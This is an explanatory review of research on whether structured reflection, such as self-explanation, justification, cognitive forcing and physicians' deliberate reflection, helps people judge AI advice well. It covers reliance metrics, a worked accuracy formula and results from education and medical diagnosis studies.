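# Does structured reflection improve critical thinking when people receive AI advice?

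## What structured reflection is, and how its effect on advice-taking is measured

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), volunteers judged whether a hotel review was genuine or deceptive. They then saw an AI model's prediction, which could contradict their answer, and answered again. This is one of many experiments in which people consider an AI's recommendation but make the final decision themselves.

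She has little to go on. The model may have detected a pattern she missed, or it may be wrong. Structured reflection means having a person in her position take set thinking steps before or while settling on an answer. The question is whether these steps improve critical thinking when the advice comes from an AI. Critical thinking here means telling good advice or arguments from bad by examining the reasons, as shown by performance and not only by self-report. The adviser may be a simple classifier, as in the hotel task, or a large language model like those behind chatbots, which is trained on text and answers in ordinary language.

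The steps take several forms. In self-explanation, people explain to themselves why an answer, a step or a text is right or makes sense. The hotel reader, for example, would say which phrases made the writer sound like a real guest. In justification, people give much the same reasons to somebody who may check them. When prompted to consider the opposite, they list evidence against their first answer. Physicians use a more elaborate version called deliberate reflection, in which they work step by step through the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis. Other designs change only the timing and leave people free to think about whatever they choose. People must either commit to an answer before the advice appears or wait before they can see it.

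A required first answer and a delay are both cognitive forcing functions, features of a task or interface that interrupt quick acceptance. The idea comes from medicine, where it also covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and an explicit demand to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They distinguish forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, from educational strategies, which teach people about errors in judgement beforehand.

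### Quick intuition and slow deliberation

Most of these designs rest on dual-process theory. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) credits the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman with pioneering it. The theory divides reasoning into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and analytical. System 1 handles most daily decisions well enough, but it takes shortcuts that produce predictable errors.

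Buçinca and colleagues apply this to AI advice. Checking each recommendation on its merits takes effort, which people avoid, so they form a general impression of the AI's competence and decide whether to follow its advice based on that impression. A person who does not read an explanation closely may take its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent, although designers had hoped explanations would expose faulty advice. The result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A forcing function is supposed to break this habit by making people do some System 2 thinking about the case at hand.

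If effort is the limiting factor, people who enjoy effortful thinking should respond differently from people who don't. Psychologists measure this enjoyment with a questionnaire and call it need for cognition. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with high scores benefited more from cognitive forcing than people with low scores.

The theory does not imply that slower thinking is better. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) cautions against ranking System 2 above System 1 and cites a 2003 study of gastroenterology diagnosis in which intuition significantly outperformed step-by-step hypothesis testing. In his account, experts use intuition to come up with likely options, then use both systems to assess them. A procedure that overrides their intuition may therefore discard their expertise.

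People can misuse AI advice even when they make an effort. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish two failures. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, in which case telling her its accuracy could help. Or she may know its accuracy and still follow it on the wrong cases, in which case Guo and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing, incentives or a better display of information might help. But thirty more seconds of thought will probably not help the hotel reader if she knows nothing that separates fake reviews from real ones.

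### What counts as an improvement

Studies of reflection and advice report three different outcomes, which readers and sometimes researchers confuse. Accuracy with advice is the share of final answers that are right while the AI is available. Discrimination is the share of right advice that a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice that she accepts. For example, someone who accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 25 percentage points. Unaided skill is how well she later does on new cases without the AI. It has to be measured without the advice, because a person can reach good answers with help and learn nothing from them.

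A person's accuracy can rise even when their discrimination gets worse. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an aid, since it can rise merely because people accept more of the AI's advice. In their hypothetical example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and a person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad accepts half of it and gets 50% of her answers right. With one kind of explanation, she accepts only 30% of the advice, all of it right, and her accuracy rises to 60%. With another, she accepts 90%, the 10% she rejects is all right advice, and her accuracy also rises to 60%. Discrimination is the rate at which she accepts right advice minus the rate at which she accepts wrong advice. The two explanations look equally good by accuracy, but discrimination rises from zero to plus 43 points with the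 first and falls to minus 14 with the second.

A score for appropriate reliance can rise with no sign that people have become better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

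Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. An aid can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

The three outcomes do not include self-reported critical thinking. People are only moderately accurate even when reporting something simpler, such as how much they rely on AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation. People can also be wrong about what helped them more. Buçinca and colleagues cite classroom research in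 which students believed they had learned more from easy, passive instruction, though they had learned more from demanding instruction. When users say in a survey that a reflection prompt made them think harder, their answers are evidence of how the prompt felt to them.

### How studies count reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, selected from 729 search results. Most of the experiments were from 2023 to 2025. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22. Raees and Papangelis found no settled standard for the other measures, and sorted the definitions in use into three views.

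Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice. Accepting wrong advice counts as overreliance, and rejecting correct advice counts as underreliance. This comparison is simple, but it leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. Suppose the hotel reader says "genuine", the AI also predicts "genuine", and the review is fake. If she keeps her answer, it counts as overreliance, even though she may have ignored the AI entirely. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out more generally that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree.

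Another ten studies took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It counts only disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right, and it uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people ended up right when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept the right answer when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. These ratios come closest to the everyday sense of appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is better than one's own answer and keeping one's own answer when it is not. The remaining two studies took a dominance view, which measures whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse.

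Some older measures capture how much people follow AI advice, but not whether they should have. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as descriptions of reliance and distinguishes them from the harder problem of determining whether the reliance was appropriate.

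Papers may calculate overreliance differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers the cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's, and defines overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations among them to which the user switches. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. If a person disagrees with the AI on 100 two-option questions, the AI is wrong on 20 of them, and she switches to its answer on 10 of those 20, her overreliance is 50% by the first definition and 10% by the second. The definitions therefore need checking before percentages from different papers are compared.

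Measuring reliance under the appropriateness view requires a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies used a procedure that collects one before showing the advice. Requiring a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, so the comparison groups in these studies have already done some structured reflection. An added prompt may therefore look less effective than it would against a comparison group that sees the advice straight away. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may anchor on their first answer.

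Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for a different reason. Under that definition, whether a choice was appropriate depends on how the case turned out, but a sensible person who follows a very reliable adviser will sometimes be wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. The participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but nearly all their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal is generous because it assumes every outcome could be known from what was on the screen, but Guo and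 colleagues report the same conclusions with a more conservative version. If they are right, a prompt that only made those participants warier of the AI would have barely improved their performance.

### When caution pays and when it costs

A short formula connects discrimination to accuracy in tasks with two options. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that a person accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then

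accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The first term covers right advice that she accepts, and the second covers wrong advice that she rejects. In a two-option task, rejecting wrong advice leaves her with the right answer. With more options, she can reject wrong advice and still pick a wrong answer, which makes the second term smaller. Schoeffer and colleagues use the same sum, correct acceptances plus correct overrides, but here it is written in terms of rates.

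Suppose a reflection prompt makes people more careful, so that the share of right recommendations they accept (a) falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and the share of wrong ones they accept (b) falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Discrimination rises from 0.25 to 0.35. But if the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy falls from 0.82, slightly better than the AI alone, to 0.78, slightly worse. This is because, out of 1,000 recommendations, the prompt leads people to reject 80 more right ones and only 40 more wrong ones.

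| Share of advice that is right (p) | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 67.5% | +5.0 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 82.0% | 78.0% | −4.0 |
| 0.95 | 91.75% | 83.25% | −8.5 |

Only the adviser's accuracy, p, differs between rows; the people and the prompt are the same. The prompt raises people's accuracy when the fall in b, multiplied by 1 − p, exceeds the fall in a, multiplied by p. If b falls by 0.20 and a falls by 0.10, the prompt raises accuracy when p is below 2/3 and lowers it when p is above 2/3.

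For the prompt to help, b has to fall by more than p/(1 − p) times as much as a. That multiple is 1 for an AI that is right half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. At 95% the prompt in the example cannot help, because b starts at 0.70 and would have to fall by more than 1.90. At that accuracy, even a prompt that stopped people from ever accepting wrong advice would help only if it lowered a by less than about 3.7 percentage points.

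The rise in discrimination could also come from greater caution alone. Someone who accepts nearly all advice has little room to show a gap between a and b, so the gap can widen when they become more reluctant to accept advice. Signal detection theory can help check this because it separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells good advice from bad, from their overall readiness to accept it. Under its standard model, sensitivity in the example is 1.12 without the prompt and 1.04 with it. A person who became more reluctant, but no better at judging advice, could therefore produce figures much like these.

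Experiments tend to use AIs whose accuracy falls at the end of the table that favours reflection. The two AIs in *Adjust for Trust* were right 71% and 64% of the time, on either side of the break-even point in the example. With the less accurate AI, the example's prompt would raise accuracy by 0.8 points. Experimenters include this many errors because they need them to measure b. Each participant in that work saw 30 problems, and an AI that is right 95% of the time would have given each participant only one or two wrong recommendations, which is too few. But an accuracy gain measured with an AI that is often wrong does not carry over to one that is seldom wrong. The solution is to report a and b separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends for responses to right and wrong outputs, and then recalculate accuracy for the p of the setting in question.

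That calculation counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. At p = 0.95, the example's prompt leads people to reject 95 more right recommendations per 1,000 and accept 10 fewer wrong ones. That would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than 9.5 times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it might in some medical decisions. The values of a and b may also change with p. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on automation that often failed. Rates from an experiment with many AI errors are therefore at best a rough guide to how the same people would treat a more accurate adviser.

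## Explaining and justifying one's own answers without a machine

Research on self-explanation began with a 1989 study in which Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to study an introductory physics text and then talk through three worked examples, which are problems printed with their solutions. These solutions often leave out the reasons for their steps. The four students who later solved more of the chapter's problems (82%, against 46% for the other four) had also given more explanations per example (15.3 against 2.8). According to *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a later report on the same study, explaining the examples gave students general knowledge that filled gaps in their grasp of the principles. But the students chose how much to explain, so those who understood the physics may have had more to say.

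In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether the explaining itself helped. They gave 14 eighth-graders a passage about the human circulatory system, printed one sentence to a page, and prompted them to explain what each of its 101 sentences meant. According to Seneca, an education site, the prompts included asking what new information a line provides and whether it raises a question. The experimenter also asked what a part of the system was for at 22 points, and asked for clarification whenever an answer was vague. Ten other students read the passage twice without prompts.

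The researchers counted only inferences that went beyond the text as self-explanations, so a paraphrase would not have counted. For example, one student read that the septum divides the heart, with the right side pumping blood to the lungs and the left side pumping it to the rest of the body. From this, the student inferred that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up.

Both groups took a test before reading and a longer one afterwards, in a separate session. Some questions had answers in the text, while others required an inference, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve. Students could look back at the passage, so the test measured understanding more than memory. Scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the other group. On the two hardest sets of questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

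The experiment does not show that explaining alone produced the difference. The prompted students spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage and the others 1 hour 6 minutes, although the second reading was meant to make the times roughly equal. The experimenter's questions about what each part was for also drew attention to material on the test. The prompted students had slightly higher scores on a standard achievement test, but they kept their advantage when Chi and colleagues adjusted for this. The size of the benefit remains uncertain because the experiment had only 24 volunteers, all from one school.

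### How much explaining helps people learn

In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bisra and colleagues combined 64 studies of this kind, with 69 comparisons and 5,917 participants. In each comparison, some learners had a prompt or instruction to explain and others did not. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the unprompted learners.

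The benefit was 0.67 when the comparison group received no additional explanation, but 0.35 when it received a ready-made explanation of the same points. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an explanation at all, whoever produces it. The rest may come from connecting new information with what one already knows, as Bisra and colleagues suggest.

The type of prompt may matter too. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers from the Technical University of Munich, gives the meta-analysis's results for each type:

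| What the prompt asked learners to do | Average effect, in standard deviations | Number of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the next step and explain why | 1.37 | 1 |
| Define or elaborate a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify somebody else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify their own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| Explain their planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |
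| Several of these | 0.70 | 8 |
| Something else | 0.32 | 4 |

These averages come from different studies, so differences in the tasks or the learners may explain the gap between elaborating a concept and justifying a choice. Apart from the result for prediction, which rests on one comparison, follow-up tests established only that prompts about concepts worked better than prompts about planning or performance. The row on justifying somebody else's choice is probably the closest to AI advice, because a user who explains a recommendation gives reasons for an answer she did not produce. But the eight comparisons in that row measured learning, not the ability to spot a bad choice.

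Explaining also takes time that learners could spend on something else. The average effect was 0.72 in studies where the explainers took longer and 0.41 in those with no detectable difference in time. These averages did not differ significantly, and most studies did not report how long learners took. Still, 0.41 is the better estimate of what explaining adds beyond longer study.

Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, combined 26 published mathematics experiments. They too found that the effect of self-explanation was not significantly smaller when study time was comparable, though they had to judge study time from the design when a paper did not report it. They also describe an experiment by McEldoon and colleagues that compared self-explanation with solving extra problems. Explaining had modest benefits over the extra practice,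 and only on some parts of the test.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Immediately after the lesson, prompted students in the mathematics experiments scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on concepts and 0.46 higher on adapting a method to new kinds of problem. In the experiments with a test one week to one month after the lesson, the benefit for adapting a method was 0.32, but there was no benefit for concepts (−0.05). Only seven of the 26 experiments took place in a realistic classroom setting, and four of those used computer tutoring systems.

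Both meta-analyses may overstate the benefit if experiments that found none went unpublished. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues included only published work. Bisra and colleagues calculated that it would take 274 missing studies with no effect to bring their average below 0.1, and concluded that publication bias was not a plausible threat. This calculation makes it unlikely that missing studies explain the whole effect, but it does little to establish whether the true average is 0.55 or 0.35.

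### From learning to judgement

In most of these experiments, the material learners explained was correct, and they could assume so. People weighing evidence or advice cannot assume this, and a prompt that helps them understand a true passage may not help them spot a false one.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They tried to correct this failure in two experiments with 150 participants. One experiment concerned new evidence on social issues, which people tend to read as support for the view they already hold. The other concerned first impressions of someone's personality, which people tend to test by looking for evidence that fits.

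In both experiments, Lord and colleagues either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair did in both experiments. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with no instruction would have been, because the request to be fair made the experimenters' wishes more obvious. Participants who only wanted to please them should have responded to it at least as well. The request probably worked less well because most people believe they are already being fair, so it gives them nothing new to do.

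However, reducing bias does not always improve an answer. Zenker (2018), writing about legal decisions, counts a debiasing technique as successful only if the new decision differs from what a mental shortcut would have produced and meets a standard of correctness, such as the law. Someone whose first view was right could lose confidence in it by dwelling on the opposite. To detect this, experimenters need to use questions with known answers and count the right answers that people abandon as well as the wrong ones.

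*Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) did use questions with known answers. Its preregistered online experiment, with 1,748 participants, compared two control groups with five ways of encouraging reflection: a delay, recalling a memory, being asked to justify one's decisions, a short training in avoiding common biases, and a combination of methods. The experiment measured performance on the second version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. One question is what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. "First" comes to mind quickly, but the answer is second.

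Both the training and the request for a justification improved performance, but Isler and colleagues found no evidence that the delay or the memory task did. With 1,748 people in seven conditions, or about 250 in each if the groups were equal, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from waiting. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people reflect whenever they have time to. A person who has to give a reason for "first" must picture the race, and will probably notice the mistake. Waiting doesn't require them to picture it, so they can remain sure of the wrong answer.

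The justification result is the most encouraging one here for AI advice because the prompt is easy to add and requires no prior training. But the test questions suit the prompt unusually well, since they require no special knowledge and anyone who checks the tempting answer carefully can see that it is wrong. The participants also received no advice, so the experiment measured only how well they corrected their own first thoughts.

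### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

People can also make worse choices when they analyse their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who did not. According to JoVE's summary of the study, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the preferences of students who did not analyse their reasons were very similar to the experts' ratings.

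In their second study, Wilson and Schooler compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both kinds of analysis reduced agreement with the experts. *Thinking Too Much* suggests that people who analyse their reasons may focus on suboptimal criteria and base their choices on them, while those who assess many attributes may make more moderate judgements and distinguish less between the options.

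Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for judging preferences. A forum commenter on *Thinking Too Much* notes that if the experts judged the jams without introspection, students who did introspect would differ from them. A student may also have good personal reasons for preferring a course that experts rate lower. The proposed mechanism does not depend on that standard, though. The reason that is easiest to put into words may not be the best guide to the right answer. Someone who must explain why a hotel review looks fake might focus on its spelling mistakes, because they are easy to point to, and abandon a vaguer impression that was more accurate.

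Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude is not harmful in itself, and that one could even see the new attitude as better informed. In arguing that giving reasons can do harm, they assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. This may explain why giving reasons helped in one set of experiments and hurt in another. On trick questions, the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, so asking for reasons gives people a chance to correct it. With jam, people's initial preferences were already close to the experts' ratings, so analysis could do little except move them away. If this is right, a justification prompt should help most where people's quick judgements are poor and they can state the reasons that matter.

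Explaining can also do harm by leading people to overgeneralise, as Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder reported in 2013. Someone looking for a reason that covers every case may settle on a broad rule and pay too little attention to exceptions. With a fairly reliable AI, wrong recommendations are the exceptions. A user who has explained to herself why the system is good at a task might apply that explanation to a case where the system fails.

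Prompts can also draw attention away from other parts of a task. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe experiments on probability and tax law in which prompts about principles improved people's knowledge of the principles but reduced their knowledge of the procedures. In the tax experiment, the prompted learners wrote more detailed explanations and did fewer calculations. In another experiment, prompts that focused students on procedures harmed their grasp of the concepts. The review *Eliciting explanations* (2016) refers to a growing number of studies in which self-explanation improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. So a user who writes a paragraph about the reasons an AI gives may spend less effort checking the figures behind them.

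### Explaining something that may be false

The benefits of self-explanation depend heavily on whether what a person explains is true. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found three studies that compared explaining correct information with explaining one's own reasoning before any feedback. In all three, people who explained correct information learned the procedures better. One was Siegler's 1995 experiment with five-year-olds. Some children tried each problem and then explained the correct solution, some explained their own solution before learning whether it was right, and some explained nothing. The children who explained correct solutions later solved substantially more problems, while those who explained their own solutions did no better than those who explained nothing.

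The children's own solutions were often wrong, so many of them spent their time justifying a mistake. The experiment does not show that this made them worse, since they did as well as the children who had no prompt, but explaining an answer did not automatically expose its errors. A person who tries to explain why an answer is right will usually find a reason, and may then be more convinced than before. This would be a particular danger with a fluent adviser whose wrong recommendations are as easy to rationalise as its right ones.

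Explaining errors can help when people know the answers are wrong. In a computer tutoring experiment by Booth and colleagues, algebra students who explained both correct and incorrect worked examples came to understand the concepts better than students who explained only correct ones. Results from an earlier experiment by Siegler also favoured explaining both why right answers are right and why wrong answers are wrong. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend the practice but note that only a few studies support it. They think the contrast helps learners tell correct ideas from incorrect ones, which is close to what people need to do with advice.

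A teacher, however, can label an example as wrong before asking students to explain it, but nobody can do this for a user whose AI has just made a recommendation. A prompt to explain why the recommendation is right suits correct advice but works against the user when the advice is wrong. Her accuracy might still improve if the AI is usually right, because accepting more advice, both correct and wrong, can then raise accuracy even as she gets worse at telling the two apart.

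Asking the reader to consider only why the recommendation might be wrong has the opposite risk, because she could end up rejecting good advice. In a more balanced version, she would write the best reason on each side and the observation that would decide between them. For the hotel review, she might write that it mentions a specific room, which a real guest would know, but that its praise could apply to any hotel. She could then check whether the details about the room are correct. If she can't check them, she has two plausible arguments and still has to guess.

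## Structured reflection in medical diagnosis

Physicians already have a balanced prompt of this kind, and researchers have tested it on cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues in Rotterdam developed deliberate reflection to stop physicians relying too heavily on a first impression. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. The physician reads the case and writes down a first diagnosis. She then goes back to the case and lists the findings that support the diagnosis, those that count against it, and those she would expect if it were true but that are absent. She does the same for two alternative diagnoses, one at a time. Finally, she ranks all three by likelihood and chooses the most likely.

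In an invented case, a 38-year-old man has had sharp chest pain for a day. It gets worse when he breathes in or lies flat, and eases when he sits forward. He had a cold with a fever last week, and three days ago he took a ten-hour flight. His temperature, pulse and oxygen level are normal. He has no cough, breathlessness or leg swelling, and his lungs and heart sound normal. Long flights can cause blood clots, so the physician's first thought is a clot in the lung.

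| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clot in the lung (first diagnosis) | Long flight; pain on breathing in | Pain eases when he sits forward | Breathlessness, fast pulse, low oxygen, swollen leg | 2 |
| Pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) | Pain worse lying flat and better sitting forward; recent cold | Nothing clear | Scratching sound from the heart | 1 |
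| Pneumonia | Recent fever; pain on breathing in | Normal temperature; clear lungs | Cough, low oxygen | 3 |

Most of the evidence against a clot comes from what the man does not have, so a physician who considered only the findings that are present would miss most of that evidence. Even if a clot ranks low, she would probably still test for one, because missing it could kill him.

The student can fill in the table only with what she knows. If she had never learned that sitting forward eases the pain of pericarditis, she would not write it in that row, and the clot might stay at the top. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* (Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends cases that are challenging but that a student knows enough to think about. It also distinguishes deliberate reflection, in which she compares the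 diagnoses with one another, from self-explanation, in which she would work out why an inflamed sac hurts more when the man lies flat.

### Correcting errors with reflection

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues tried to induce availability bias and then tested whether reflection would correct it. Availability bias means overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. Thirty-six internal medicine residents (physicians in training) first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using deliberate reflection.

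| Average score out of 4 | Other cases, diagnosed quickly | Lookalikes, diagnosed quickly | Lookalikes, after reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents showed availability bias. They did worse on the lookalikes than on the other cases, and they gave the diagnosis from the first phase twice as often for the lookalikes. Reflection recovered three quarters of the difference in their scores. But the first-year residents did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases, and reflection improved their scores too, so it cannot have helped them by removing this bias. A later experiment with 117 residents used the same method and did not find a significant availability bias. The evidence that scores improve after reflection is therefore stronger than the evidence that reflection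 corrects availability bias.

The residents had already seen each lookalike once when they reflected on it. No comparison group took a second look without instructions, so some of the gain may have come from the second look itself. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) describes an editorial in which Stephen Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center objected that Mamede and colleagues had not considered the extra time reflection takes. They thought physicians would have to use reflection selectively, and the experiment did not show how to recognise when a useful shortcut had become harmful.

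In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012) reanalysed an earlier experiment to see more closely which errors reflection removes. In that experiment, 34 residents and 50 fourth-year medical students diagnosed four cases quickly and four by deliberate reflection. Five experienced internists classified the diagnoses without knowing which method had produced them. They also identified findings in each case that were likely to catch a physician's attention and suggest a plausible but wrong disease. For example, a patient whose muscles are weak because of an overactive thyroid may also be taking a statin, a cholesterol drug that can itself damage muscle. The long flight in the invented case above is this kind of distraction.

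The residents got 58 of 136 diagnoses right (43%) when they worked quickly and 71 of 136 (52%) when they reflected. Their errors due to distracting findings fell from 29 to 16, while the numbers of other errors changed little. The students did not benefit from reflection. Mamede and colleagues suggest that reflection drew the residents' attention to less obvious findings, whose significance they already knew, while the students did not know enough to recognise them.

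This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers did not vary the distracting findings, so they could not show that those findings caused the errors. They also encouraged speed in the quick condition. Residents had eight minutes per case in both conditions, but in the quick one they had to leave time for a word puzzle. The increase of nine percentage points is therefore relative to hurried diagnosis, and it could be smaller relative to a physician's usual pace.

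### Mixed results with students

Medical students sometimes benefit from structured reflection. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), 61 final-year students in Brazil looked at 12 pictures of skin conditions. They had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis and rate their confidence in it. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 of them listed findings for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other 28 searched a puzzle for unrelated medical terms. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

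The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, and the others 38.4%. However, the reflecting group was already ahead on the first diagnosis, by 46.0% to 40.5%. The reflecting group's accuracy then rose by 3.8 points, while the other group's fell by 2.1. The difference between these changes, about 6 points, is a better estimate of the benefit than the final gap of 11. Even this estimate is uncertain because Costa Filho and colleagues assigned whole classes alternately to the two groups instead of randomising individual students.

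Reflection did not measurably improve calibration. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 15 percentage points in the reflecting group and 20 in the other group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Costa Filho and colleagues had expected looking for contrary evidence to reduce students' overconfidence, but on the six hardest pictures, confidence exceeded accuracy by 37 points with reflection and 35 without it. Students who could not identify a condition often did not realize how likely they were to be wrong. They would struggle to decide when to accept someone else's diagnosis, even after thinking carefully about their own.

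*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) describes a larger experiment, which found no benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 186 fourth- and fifth-year students in Ireland to three groups. All the students diagnosed four written cases, one each of appendicitis, a liver infection, colon cancer and the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome. The first group gave only a first impression. The second group also completed a short reflection table with two alternative diagnoses, and the third a long one with six, although students in the third group came up with only three alternatives on average.

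| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis somewhere in the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Short reflection | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Long reflection | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, and reflection probably had no sizeable benefit. Combining the two reflecting groups gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 2, calculated from the reported averages and spreads.

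The students naturally included the correct diagnosis more often when they made three or more guesses than when they made one, but they often failed to choose it. They changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting an error in 30 and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 40. This split could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the students had become good at judging which diagnosis to keep. Their confidence did not change significantly.

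Lambe and colleagues suggest two explanations. Students may already reason analytically when asked for a first impression, because they have too little experience to recognise diseases at a glance. The cases were also difficult but not complex, since none involved a second disease, and earlier work had found that reflection was particularly helpful in complex cases. The table supports a third possibility, that the students could think of the right disease but lacked the knowledge to prefer it to the others.

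*Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* (Fink, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether practice with reflection improves later diagnoses. The 121 medical students interviewed virtual patients by choosing from a menu of 69 questions and watching actors' answers on video. Two groups had reflection phases while practising, one halfway through each case and the other just before the final diagnosis. A third group practised without them. On later cases, where no group had to reflect, the three groups were about equally accurate.

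This result concerns unaided skill, so it does not rule out that reflection helps while students are doing it. All three groups also watched an expert's solution after each practice case, which may have taught them most of what reflection could have. Fink and colleagues also note that written cases provide all the findings from the start, while a student interviewing a patient has to find them. If she never asks whether the pain eases when the patient sits forward, for example, she can't include that finding in her table.

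### What the reviews found

*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies of ways to improve physicians' and students' reasoning. Five tested guided reflection, and all five found some benefit, though one found it only for complex cases. This was the most consistent record of any approach in the review. But largely the same researchers had conducted four of the five studies, and Lambe and colleagues called for replication by other teams. Lambe then led one such test, the 2018 experiment with 186 students.

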